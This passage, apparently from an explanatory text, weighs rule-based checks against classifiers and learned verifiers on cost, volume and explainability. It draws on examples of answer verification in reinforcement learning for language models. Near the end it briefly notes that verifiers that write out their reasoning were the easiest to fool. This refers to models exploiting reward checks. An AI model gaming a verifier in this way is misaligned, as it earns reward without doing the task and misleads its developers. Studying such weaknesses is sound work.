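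High volume favors a rule only if the better check is too expensive to run on everything. Anthropic couldn't afford to have Sonnet read its whole training collection, but it could afford a small classifier, which gave it an option besides a word list and a large model. In the cost formula, volume multiplies running costs and the savings from fewer errors equally. Higher volume also spreads the cost of building a classifier over more texts, which makes the classifier more attractive.

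The last condition that favours rules is a need to explain each decision. An operator can point to the exact word or pattern that triggered a rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, adds that developers can reason about what a rule-based reward pushes a model towards because they know how the program computes it. But a rule's decision can be easy to explain and still be wrong. When a rule rejects "45°", the operator learns only that the two expressions don't match. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a learned verifier converted degrees to radians, showed the calculation and correctly accepted the answer. However, verifiers that write out their reasoning were also the easiest to fool, while xVerify, which resisted exploitation best, gives no reasons.
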